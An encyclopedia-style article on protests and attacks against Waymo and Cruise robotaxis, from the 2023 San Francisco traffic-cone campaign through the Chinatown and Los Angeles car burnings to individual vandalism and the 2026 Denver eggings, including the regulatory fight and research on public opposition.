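# Attacks on Waymo vehicles, the traffic-cone protests and public opposition to robotaxis

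## Robotaxis in San Francisco and the traffic-cone protests of 2023

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads, with no human driver aboard, within an area set by its operator. Since 2023, people in several American cities have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, set them on fire, slashed their tyres and trapped them with riders inside. The first of these cases to become widely known was a protest in San Francisco in July 2023.

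Two companies ran robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Their cars had been a familiar sight for years, first with a "safety driver" at the wheel and later with nobody. By August 2023, Waymo had about 100 cars out at a time, and Cruise had about 100 by day and 300 by night, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR report carried by KQED.

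San Francisco had little say over robotaxis because California leaves the regulation of autonomous vehicles to two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put driverless cars on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber and Lyft, decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The city can issue traffic tickets and collect complaints. Its *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* page directs residents who want to contact a regulator to the CPUC.

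In early summer 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo could charge only with a safety driver in the car. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) describes these limits in *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), the press release announcing that it had lifted them. Both companies had asked to charge fares throughout the city at any hour, and the CPUC planned to vote on the requests on 13 July.

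### The Week of Cone

Coning means putting a traffic cone on the hood of a driverless car to stop it, as a protest. The tactic was made famous by Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport and against cars of every kind. The group grew out of a 2021 dispute over the Great Highway, a seaside road that had been car-free during the pandemic before the mayor reopened it to traffic. Members told the local website Broke-Ass Stuart, in *Safe Street Rebel*, that the group has no leader, staff or legal form, and that some of them learn of its actions from the news.

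The group's earlier stunts were mild. In 2022 members targeted vehicles parked in the Valencia Street bike lanes, carrying signs that read "So sorry, just a minute", like the notes drivers leave on windscreens. They also put up about two dozen home-made signs showing routes and hours at bus stops that were easy to miss, and the city's transit agency took many of them down.

The cone tactic began by chance, if a member's account in Vice's *Week of Cone* is right. A few members were out walking one night when they saw a robotaxi standing still with a cone on its hood. They could not tell whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there because the car had already broken down, so they tried putting a cone on a robotaxi themselves.

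Nobody outside the companies has fully explained why the cones stop the cars. The group suspected that a cone partly hides the road from the car's lidar, the laser sensors on the roof. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo said the protesters misunderstood its cars but gave no other explanation, and neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when NPR asked. The cars probably stop because their software is cautious. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who has studied open-source driving data, told NPR that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, the cars sometimes stop when they could safely go on. A human driver would get out and remove the cone. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, but according to *Lessons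 from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), they answered requests for help from the cars' computers and did not steer, so somebody had to come and free the car in person.

On 5 July 2023 the group announced a "Week of Cone" on Twitter and TikTok and invited everyone to join in. TechCrunch, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Haters In San Francisco Are Disabling the AVs With Traffic Cones*, described the campaign as an attempt to get more residents to send comments to the CPUC before the vote.

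A reporter from Mission Local went out with the group on the night of 8 July. Four people on bicycles met at Duboce Park with cones in their front baskets. Their rules were to leave cars with passengers alone and to keep away from bus stops and from cars in the middle of an intersection. They said they wanted to be "provocative", not disruptive. That night they tried to cone a Waymo whose windows were too dark to see through, and a woman inside swore at them. Afterwards the group agreed that somebody would call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

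The protesters stopped three cars that evening, a Waymo and two Cruises. On the best night of the week they stopped about ten, including at least one Cruise car more than once. AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) put the week's total in the dozens. The disruption was small for a night fleet of several hundred cars, especially since company crews could arrive within ten minutes. Cruise said the conings had no significant effect on its service.

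The protest was more successful as publicity. One of the group's posts had 4.6 million views within four days, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews. Members thought the protest spread because a robotaxi with a cone on its hood looks like a unicorn, which makes even people who like robotaxis laugh. The view count reflects how funny the picture was at least as much as how many people agreed with the protest.

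### The arguments and the replies

In nearly every interview, members' first complaint was that San Franciscans had never agreed to be "guinea pigs" for private companies. A state body would make the decision, which made the lack of consent worse. Manissa Maharawal, an American University scholar who has studied the city's tech protests, told NPR that residents rarely get much say when companies test products on them. NPR's reporter described the cones as part of a long line of protests against the city's tech industry, in which activists had blockaded Google's commuter buses and people had thrown rental scooters into San Francisco Bay. Maharawal recalled another protest in which scooters were burned in front of a Google bus.

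The group also argued that robotaxis block buses and fire engines, that their cameras record everyone on the street without permission, and that they draw money and attention away from public transport. Its underlying objection was to cars themselves, which better software could not resolve. A member told Vice, "Whoever or whatever is driving, a car is still a car." Some of the group's claims went too far. One video said the cars had killed a person, presumably referring to the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. A Waymo had run over a dog, but neither Waymo's nor Cruise's cars had killed a person.

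City records supported the protesters' complaint that robotaxis blocked streets. According to the city's submission, as summarised in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. In early July 2023 the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, counted 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars running over hoses and driving into active fire scenes. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) repeated her figure and also cited 12 reported incidents involving the city's buses and trains between September 2022 and March 2023. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and other city bodies later wrote that by August the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents of various kinds.

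These counts are good evidence that the problem was real and recurrent, but poor evidence of how large it was. The fire department's count is 66 in one report and 55 in others, and the 55 covers six months according to NPR but a year and a half according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023). None of the figures comes with a rate for human drivers, who also block fire engines. Incidents may also have been undercounted, since 911 calls capture only the stops that people reported, and large parts of the companies' own data were blacked out in the public versions.

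Waymo called coning "vandalism" that encouraged unsafe and disrespectful behaviour on the roads, and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Cruise said it had given free rides to late-night workers and delivered two million meals to people short of food, and that stopping its cars risked causing congestion for residents.

The transit agency shared much of the protesters' complaint and repeated its own worries about disabled robotaxis, but said it did not endorse any action that might increase their number on the streets. The protesters objected to robotaxis stopping in the road, yet coning caused more of these stops. The rules about bus stops and intersections only partly addressed this problem.

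Some cyclists disagreed with the group. In comments under Mission Local's article, several readers who said they cycled daily or owned no car wrote that they would rather share the street with a robotaxi than with a drunk or distracted human. The companies also defended their cars' safety. Waymo told AFP that it had driven over a million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and Cruise claimed three million miles without a death or life-threatening injury in KTVU's *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods*. American drivers kill roughly one person per hundred million miles, so a few million miles without a death provided almost no evidence of whether robotaxis were more or less deadly than human drivers.

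It was unclear whether coning was a crime. The San Francisco police had not answered that question when Mission Local published, and the DMV referred KTVU to the local police. Vice pointed out that vandalism under California law means defacing, damaging or destroying property, which a cone resting on a hood does not obviously do. Waymo did not reply when asked how the word applied. One Mission Local reader suggested that the state vehicle code's sections on tampering and interfering with a driver would fit better. The members thought the cones were legally "more edgy" than their earlier stunts and kept their names out of the press. The reports by Mission Local, Vice, KTVU and NPR mention no arrests or charges.

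### What objectors wrote to the CPUC

The comments that residents sent to the CPUC are a wider sample of the city than the four cyclists with cones. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), Nordhoff, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, sorted the contents of 325 comments into themes. The comments were submitted between February 2020 and 13 August 2023 and contained 2,283 sentences. Most of the writers seemed to have encountered robotaxis as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and only a few reported having ridden in one.

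To count the themes, Nordhoff gave each a list of keywords and had a program look for sentences that contained at least two of them.

| Theme | What commenters described | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict situations | Near misses, collisions, having to jump aside | 76 |
| Missing communication | No driver to exchange a look or a gesture with | 76 |
| Blocked traffic | Stalled cars holding up buses and ambulances | 52 |
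| Accessibility | No help for disabled or older riders | 51 |
| Data privacy | Cameras and microphones recording the street | 42 |
| Unpredictability | Sudden stops and odd turns | 26 |
| Public engagement | Testing without residents' consent | 25 |
| Jobs | Taxi drivers losing their living | 19 |
| Safety benefits | Cars that drive better than people do | 1 |
| Illegal driving | Running red lights and stop signs | 0 |

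The zero for illegal driving in the last row is wrong. Nordhoff quotes several people who complained about illegal driving, including one who wrote that a Cruise car "ran a stop sign". The program missed that sentence because it contains none of the keywords for that category. The program also undercounted praise, finding only one comment about safety benefits, although the paper prints eight favourable comments. Nordhoff acknowledges that the two-keyword rule explains some of the low numbers.

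The rule can also overcount. The list for missing communication includes "pedestrian", "cyclist", "crosswalk" and "cross", so a sentence about a pedestrian in a crosswalk can count as a match even if it doesn't mention eye contact. All the themes together have 422 hits, so at least four fifths of the sentences matched nothing. The quotations are more useful than the table. They show that people worried about being hit, about having nobody to look at or shout at, and about being stuck behind a stalled car. The ranking of these worries is much less certain.

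The public comments to the CPUC are not a representative sample of opinion, because people chose whether to comment and could read earlier comments, and Safe Street Rebel had spent July urging people to write. The formal responses to Cruise's application in the winter of 2022–23 are not representative either, but they showed nearly the opposite picture. The CPUC received 39 letters in support, from groups such as the National Federation of the Blind, merchants' associations and neighbourhood centres. It received one protest, from the city's agencies, and two letters of concern.

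Nordhoff also adapts a scale from earlier research on how people receive new computer systems at work. It runs from acceptance, measured by use, to resistance, measured by disuse. Resistance ranges from passive (making excuses or delaying) to active (voicing objections, forming coalitions or asking others to step in) to aggressive (strikes, boycotts or sabotage). Nordhoff argues that researchers should treat resistance as a response to legitimate concerns and study it as seriously as acceptance, instead of looking only for ways to overcome it.

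On this scale, the letters to the CPUC are active resistance. Coning is close to the aggressive end because it disables a car, though without breaking anything; KQED later called it "largely non-destructive". The scale fits less well in another way, because it measures acceptance by use, and most objectors opposed having the cars around them rather than riding in them. Other people in the city wanted rides, and more than 80,000 were on Waymo's waiting list that same summer.

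### The vote, and the end of Cruise's permit

The CPUC postponed its decision on the expansion twice, finally to 10 August. The public hearing was long because hundreds of robotaxis were operating in the city, the fire chief openly opposed the expansion and a protest had gone viral. Several blind people spoke in favour of the expansion, while several wheelchair users spoke against it because the cars could not carry them.

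The commission approved both applications three to one, with one member absent. Genevieve Shiroma, who did not oppose robotaxis in general, voted no because she wanted the companies to explain first why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews and what they would do about it. John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's top lawyer before he joined the commission, dismissed the fire department's reports as "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor" and said that safety was the DMV's responsibility. In the CPUC's press release, he conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers.

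The procedure gave objectors few grounds for opposing Cruise's application. Under rules from 2020, the CPUC's staff had to check whether the application was complete and whether Cruise's plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. The city's complaints concerned people outside the car. Staff ruled that the complaints did not qualify as a formal protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on objections to policy, and filed them as a "response". An argument about consent fell even further outside the scope of such a review. The commissioners acknowledged "continuing and emerging challenges" to public safety but attached no new conditions to deal with them.

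The protest failed to stop the expansion. The delay was the only concession opponents won before the vote, and the Los Angeles Times credited it to city officials, who had been fighting the expansion since the winter. The cones may have helped by making the dispute widely known, but no evidence separates their effect from that of the city's opposition.

Cruise's own collisions affected what happened after the vote more than its opponents did. Within days, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV made the company halve its fleet. The City of San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend its approval, and in September the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2023) and two other city bodies applied for a rehearing. On 2 October, a human-driven car struck a woman downtown and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet (Automotive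 Dive, 2024).

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, for reasons unrelated to the cone protests, which had stopped cars for only a few minutes at a time. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the crash, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023).

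Waymo kept its permits, and in the later interview with Broke-Ass Stuart, members of Safe Street Rebel still spoke of coning its cars. Their rules were much the same as before: nothing physically dangerous, and no coning of cars that were occupied or on bus routes.

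## The burning of Waymo cars in Chinatown in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025

The crowds that destroyed Waymo cars in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025 had no spokesperson and made no demands about robotaxis, unlike Safe Street Rebel, which explained its reasons in repeated interviews. The only evidence of whether the crowds meant to attack robotaxis as such is what people in them did, shouted and painted on the cars.

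### Chinatown, 10 February 2024

Thousands of people were out in San Francisco's Chinatown on the Saturday when the Lunar New Year began in 2024. Just before nine that evening, a Waymo dropped off a passenger near Jackson Street and Grant Avenue, as De Pacina reported in *14-year-old boy suspected of setting fire to SF Chinatown robotaxi* (2024). The empty car was then stuck in the middle of a packed street, because Waymo's cars stay put if moving might hit someone.

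In 2024, someone climbed onto the hood of a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* describes videos in which one person breaks the windows with a skateboard and another writes on the side of the car. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes a clip in which the crowd cheers as the window-breaking starts. In another video, someone shouts "Light that shit on fire!", according to Gizmodo's *Cops Say 14-Year-Old Kid Torched Waymo Self-Driving Car*. Somebody then threw a firework inside, and onlookers filmed the car as it burned. Nobody was hurt, and firefighters heard that around ten people had taken part.

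Two days after the fire, Mayor London Breed called it an "isolated incident" and the work of "a reckless few" (City of San Francisco, *Mayor London Breed on the Arson Incident of an Autonomous Vehicle*, 2024). She worried most that a fire could spread through Chinatown's tightly packed buildings. She also counted autonomous vehicles among the "exciting, emerging technologies" that the city was proud of. The police had not yet named a suspect or established a motive, so "isolated" was her own judgement.

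The police seem to have changed their minds about who burned the Waymo. In late February they arrested a man suspected of setting several cars on fire and connected him to the Waymo, according to SFist's *Are the Waymo and Tesla Arsonists the Same Person* (2024). Two parked Teslas had burned in the city a few days before. In April, however, the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) identified the suspect as a 14-year-old boy and did not mention the man. Officers had searched the boy's home on 27 March, and the district attorney had filed charges. The juvenile probation department was to decide whether to have him arrested. California keeps most juvenile cases confidential, and no outcome seems to have become public. No one appears to have been charged over the broken windows or the graffiti.

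People offered several explanations at the time. The Los Angeles Times placed the fire in the context of tension that had built up since the Cruise crash of October 2023, after which Waymo's cars were the obvious remaining target for anyone still angry. A Waymo had also struck a cyclist in San Francisco four days before the fire, which fits the timing better. But timing is the only evidence for either explanation. None of the reported shouts were about Cruise, the cyclist or robotaxis in general.

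The simplest explanation is that a holiday crowd got carried away. People had fireworks with them anyway, the car could not leave, and the only person charged was a 14-year-old boy. Mollman thought it was too early to tell whether a celebration had got out of hand or people had acted out of malice towards robotaxis, and little has come out since to settle it. The people with the skateboard, the pen and the firework may also have had different motives. The cheering shows that many bystanders enjoyed the sight, but it isn't enough to show that they wanted robotaxis off the streets.

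Another crowd attacked a Waymo in January 2025, in the Beverly Grove neighbourhood of Los Angeles. People kicked and jumped on the empty car, tore off a door, smashed the windscreen and flattened at least one tyre, according to *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo’s vehicles* in the Santa Monica Daily Press. The police made no arrests. There was no fire, and the newspaper gave no motive.

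### Los Angeles, 8 June 2025

The Los Angeles fires took place during protests against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE had made about 660 arrests a day in the first hundred days of Donald Trump's second term. By early June it was making more than 2,000 on some days, and senior officials wanted at least 3,000 a day, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (2025). Residents were angry about workplace raids and courthouse arrests. The protests grew when about 300 National Guard troops arrived in the county on Trump's orders on Sunday 8 June. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the deployment illegal.

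That afternoon demonstrators walked onto the 101 Freeway, and the police spent hours pushing them back. At about five o'clock a group came upon five Waymos lined up on Los Angeles Street. According to OODA Loop's *Waymo vehicles set on fire in downtown L.A. as protesters, police clash*, a summary of the Los Angeles Times' reporting, people slashed the tyres, smashed the windows, tore off doors and sprayed slogans against ICE on the bodywork. A masked man used a skateboard on the windows, as someone had in Chinatown, and another man seemed to be using a home-made flamethrower on the inside of a car. Bellan (2025) noted in *Waymo robotaxis, Lime e-scooters set ablaze during LA protests* that at one point the cars all honked their horns. Waymo said that all its riders had got out before the attack.

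The published counts differ, mostly because reporters counted at different times. OODA Loop's summary reports three of the five cars on fire. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) describes footage of the aftermath showing the charred remains of five, so the other two probably burned later in the evening. Waymo told the public radio station LAist that protesters had vandalised five cars (*Waymo is avoiding downtown LA after its taxis were vandalized*), but told Fortune's reporter that at least six had been damaged. The higher figure, in Mathews' *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (2025), covers all of Los Angeles over several days. Five burned cars and at least one more damaged elsewhere would fit nearly all the reports.

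### Did protesters summon the cars?

Several outlets reported that protesters had used Waymo's app to call the cars to the scene and then destroyed them. If so, they planned the attack and targeted Waymo in particular. Gitlin's *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* (2025) makes the claim in its headline but gives no source for it. KFI AM 640's *Waymo Suspends Downtown LA Service After Self-Driving Cars Torched* (2025) also says the cars were "summoned" to Los Angeles Street and gives no source.

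Waymo said it had no reason to think that anyone at the scene had hailed the cars in order to destroy them. In a comment added to Futurism's *Waymo Halts Service in LA*, a spokesperson said the cars "were already in the area when the environment around them shifted". Fox 11 printed much the same denial but in the next sentence described a group "apparently waiting" for the cars when they arrived. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) was more careful, stating that its reporter did not know whether protesters had ridden there in the cars, called them, or found them passing through.

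Waymo has an interest in denying that its app delivered cars to a riot. But it also has the trip records, which nobody else who commented had seen, and a false denial would have been risky with a federal investigation about to start. The story that people summoned the cars to the riot is therefore probably wrong, at least in its strong form. Waymo's wording does not rule out that some of the cars had just brought people to the protest.

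### The battery fires and the withdrawal of service

Once a lithium-ion battery gets hot enough, each failing cell heats the next, a chain reaction called thermal runaway. Temperatures in the Waymos' batteries passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and much of each car vaporised, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). The Los Angeles police told people to keep away because the fires release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, which can burn the throat and impair breathing. Firefighters at first let the cars burn, and KFI reported that the fires were out by seven.

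Mathews cites analysts' estimates of $150,000 to $200,000 per car, which would put the loss of five cars at $1 million or less. Waymo had about 1,500 cars at the time, so it could easily replace the five. The interruption to its service mattered more. Waymo removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles and stopped serving the area. It did the same in parts of San Francisco, where people were also protesting against ICE and somebody had vandalised another Waymo.

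The San Francisco restrictions lasted longer than the protests there. NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* found that the app refused trips to parts of the Mission District all week, even on quiet mornings, and labelled some destinations "unreachable". The Mission is a historically working-class and Latino neighbourhood, and some people on social media accused Waymo of "redlining", the old practice of refusing home loans in Black neighbourhoods. Uber and Lyft drivers still went there, and city buses had resumed their normal routes. The following weekend, with nationwide "No Kings" protests against Trump planned, Waymo stopped serving a much larger part of the Los Angeles area. It also temporarily grounded its fleets in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

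For a few days, the fires and the fear of further fires took far more robotaxis off the road than coning ever had. Nobody at the Los Angeles protest is on record as having asked for the robotaxis to be removed.

### Prosecutions

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for burning the Waymos. Waymo said it was coordinating with the Los Angeles police, but a police spokesperson told LAist that the department had no information about the cars: "We saw the vehicle fires on TV just as everyone else did." On 13 June the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives took over the investigation. NBC News reported that nobody had been arrested by then.

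Prosecutors charged many people over other events at the protests. Thirty faced charges by 17 June, according to *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2025). The announcement describes only a handful of the cases, none of which involves a Waymo. The only arson charge it describes is against Adam Palermo, whom prosecutors accused of throwing a burning object onto a California Highway Patrol car on the freeway that same evening.

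The burning of the patrol car led to federal convictions. Palermo, one of the defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six California Men Plead Guilty*, faced up to 20 years in prison. In August 2026 a judge sentenced another, Yachua Mauricio Flores, to three years and one month for pouring lighter fluid on the burning car and throwing an electric scooter off an overpass near officers, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Man Gets Over 3 Years for Pouring Lighter Fluid on Cruiser* (2026). No case seems to have come from the Los Angeles Waymo fires, even though each Waymo carried 29 cameras. The difference probably has a lot to do with the presence of officers, which made the patrol car cases about violence against police as well as arson. Some of the people who attacked the Waymos also wore masks, which may be part of the reason.

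A trial might have produced testimony about why people chose the Waymos. Without one, the explanations come from the company, commentators and activists.

### Were the cars the target?

Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe people had "intentionally targeted" its cars, which "happened to be present during the protests". The graffiti is the best evidence for this. The crowds attacked five Waymos, and the slogans that reporters quoted were about ICE. The crowds also damaged property unrelated to robotaxis, burning Lime rental scooters and looting a T-Mobile and an Adidas store. In San Francisco, people sprayed a Waymo with slogans against ICE and smashed the windows of a police car, as KTVU's *Cop cars, Waymos lit on fire amid anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles* shows. Four months earlier, marchers in downtown Los Angeles had vandalised a UPS delivery truck and a Waymo, according to the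 Los Angeles Police Department's *Felony Vandalism Suspect Arrested During Recent Protest NR25024jl* (2025).

The Waymos were burned only partly because they happened to be present. Plenty of other property was present in downtown Los Angeles, and the news reports describe burned Waymos, scooters and patrol cars but mention no burned private cars. The crowd may well have preferred to burn Waymos over other cars, even if it had come out because of ICE. Such a preference is hard to place on Nordhoff's scale of resistance to autonomous vehicles. Arson is aggressive, but the scale assumes that people are resisting the technology.

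One suggested reason for the preference is the cameras, which constantly film a Waymo's surroundings so that it can drive. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote after the fires that people therefore see the cars "as an extension of the police". In April 2025, 404 Media had reported that the Los Angeles police obtained footage from a parked Waymo while looking for a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. The police published the footage to ask for help in identifying the driver.

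Waymo says police need a valid legal request for its footage, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. It says it checks each request, narrows overly broad ones and sometimes refuses to hand over anything. Many requests, according to the company, come about because a witness saw a Waymo at the scene or another video showed one there. These terms rule out a live feed to the police. But they would not protect a demonstrator if a judge signed a warrant for footage of the demonstration, so a protester might understandably not want a Waymo nearby.

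It is unclear whether surveillance worried the people who burned the cars. The case that 404 Media documented was a traffic investigation by the city police, and its report did not describe Waymo giving footage to ICE. The published slogans do not mention cameras. People who attack a Waymo also risk being identified, because the car films them and Waymo has helped the police find vandals before. The surveillance explanation came from people commenting afterwards, some of whom had seen the cars as surveillance tools for years.

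Safe Street Rebel was among them, and two of its organisers spoke that week to the local website Gazetteer SF for its article *The robotaxis are scared*. One, Austin, thought the attacks made it "very clear" that there was significant opposition to Waymos. The other, Anne, called the cars "drones on the ground" that collect footage. But she also blamed the chaos on federal agents "breaking apart families" and on the local police who helped them. If she was right, the fires are weaker evidence of opposition to Waymo than Austin thought.

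Adam Millard-Ball, who directs the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave NBC News a different explanation. He said people attack robotaxis because they symbolize inequality and the power of big technology companies, not because they are autonomous. He pointed out that people attack electric scooters too. The burned Lime scooters fit his explanation, but they fit Waymo's equally well, since scooters are left on pavements and are easy to pick up and throw, as Flores did. They don't show whether people were attacking technology companies or whatever was within reach.

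The cars were also easy targets because nobody was inside. Jeff Fong, a former Lyft employee who writes about cities and technology, called them "sitting ducks" because their designers have worked so hard to keep them from hurting people that they have no defence against attackers. An ordinary driver might plead or try to get away, and would make an attacker think about injuring someone. De Guzman and Sutherland (2025), in *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, quoted activists who made much the same point approvingly. The racial justice organiser Samuel Sinyangwe mocked the idea that burning "a robot car" was violence while police were shooting people with rubber bullets. The same article mentions a Wall Street Journal report that protesters wanted to block traffic, and a car that will not drive at a crowd is ideal for that.

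This explanation fits more of the attacks than any other. It applies to a New Year party in Chinatown, to Beverly Grove and to a protest about immigration, which had little in common besides an empty Waymo and a crowd. It does not explain why people wanted to destroy something. In Los Angeles the slogans suggest the reason was ICE, while in Chinatown there may have been no real reason. The explanation also understates the danger of the attacks, given the hydrogen fluoride in one city and the crowded old buildings in the other.

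It would also make the problem hard for Waymo to solve, because the cars would still have no driver even if the company's reputation improved. Waymo declined NBC News' request for an interview about its long-term plans for dealing with arson and vandalism. Robotaxi enthusiasts on Reddit had already suggested motorcycle escorts and pepper spray.

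## Attacks by individuals, and the riders inside

People were attacking Waymo's cars years before the first traffic-cone protest. Waymo tested its vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and by the end of 2018 the Arizona Republic had reported at least 21 attacks there in about two years. People slashed tyres and threw rocks, and one man pointed a revolver at the Waymo employee behind the wheel. The vans still had safety drivers, who could take over and drive away. In San Francisco in July 2022, shortly after a skateboarding event, a crowd jumped on a Waymo car and spray-painted it. The employee inside eventually drove it out of the crowd, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*.

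A robotaxi has no driver to do that. Fortune (2025) reported that around 2023 a man with a hatchet chased several Cruise cars around San Francisco, some with passengers inside.

### Arrests in San Francisco and Los Angeles

In June 2024 Waymo told the San Francisco police that somebody had slashed the tyres of 20 of its cars within three days. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists 17 times and places. The times range from mid-afternoon to after one in the morning, and the places from the Embarcadero to the far side of Golden Gate Park. Some of the cars were carrying passengers, according to IoT World Today's *17 Self-Driving Taxis Vandalized, Alleged Tire Slasher Charged*.

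Most news reports put the number of cars at 17 because prosecutors filed 17 counts of vandalism, each for more than $400 of damage. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) linked them to a separate case about a caravan of three Waymos, which probably accounts for the other three. The cars' cameras had recorded every incident. Police arrested the 36-year-old suspect on 26 June. KQED reported that the suspect was released two days later without having to post bail. Police made a second arrest on 3 July. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and a judge ordered detention without bail. There seems to be no public report of how the case ended.

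Whoever slashed the tyres was clearly looking for Waymos, since they hit 20 of them and left every other car alone. But when a tow truck came for the suspect's overdue rental car, the suspect allegedly slashed the tyres and broke the windows of both the truck and the car, then attacked five occupied vehicles on the Embarcadero. Hostility to robotaxis doesn't explain those later attacks, and neither the police nor the prosecutors gave a motive for the attacks on the Waymos.

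The next summer, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four incidents in the South of Market district. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that he dived onto the hood of a Waymo on 4 July 2025 and put a cone over its roof sensors, then damaged two more within half an hour on 29 July. On 11 August he allegedly walked up to a Waymo with a passenger inside, yelled incoherently, stamped on the windscreen about five times, then jumped on it with both feet until it caved in. He was already on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved a damaged Waymo. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him until trial. The outcome of this case doesn't seem to be public either.

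In the second half of 2025, a gunman in Santa Monica walked up to a Waymo and fired several rounds into it, hitting one child in the arm and another in the torso. Both survived. The police said that the shooting was targeted and that the gunman had argued with the children a few blocks away earlier in the evening, so he was after the riders and would presumably have shot at them in any car. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported this but still presented the shooting as an escalation in the violence against Waymo's fleet. The gunman fled, and detectives were still going through video when the newspaper published its story.

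In the early afternoon of 11 July 2026, a bystander in East Hollywood filmed a shirtless man standing on a Waymo and pulling devices off its roof. Officers arrested the man on suspicion of vandalism, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026), which gave no motive and did not report whether the car had a rider. It is not clear whether prosecutors charged him.

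### The Denver eggings

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, across about 60 square miles. That same month, a man with a beard and a ponytail began throwing eggs at its cars. Waymo counts at least 30 eggings. Its investigator reported seven of them to the police, who believe one man was responsible for all seven.

According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, took orange cones from the boot and set them around the Waymo so that it could not leave. Then he threw the eggs, sometimes from inside his car, and drove off. The San Francisco protesters had also used cones, but he added his car as a second obstacle that the software would not drive through. Residents of Santa Monica had used a similar combination in early 2025, when they were angry about the constant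 beeping from a Waymo charging site. They blocked its entrances with cones, parked cars and their own bodies, and called it "stacking the Waymos". A judge refused Waymo's request for a restraining order against one of them.

Unlike the residents of Santa Monica, the man in Denver has not explained what he wants. The best clue to his motive is the Corolla, which is registered to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggested that he might resent driverless competition. This is a reasonable guess, and the timing fits, since the eggings began as soon as Waymo's service did. But the registration doesn't establish what the driver does for a living, and he would behave the same way if he simply enjoyed throwing eggs at driverless cars. He went after Waymos about 30 times in three months, so he was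 very probably targeting them rather than attacking whatever cars happened to be there.

The police have photographs and video of the man as well as his car's registration, but as of early December nobody had publicly identified or charged him. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the district attorney told the Denver Post. The same spokesman told the local website Denverite that prosecutors were still collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office on a legal way to stop him. The decision depends on whether the eggs damaged the cars, although it was the cones and the Corolla that stopped them. Prosecutors might decide differently if he had boxed in a car with a rider inside, but none of the reports mentions one.

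Waymo disagreed about the damage. It had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning, although Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* gives this as an upper limit. That is about $67 per egging if it covers 30 eggings, or about $290 if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported. Lost fares would add to either figure.

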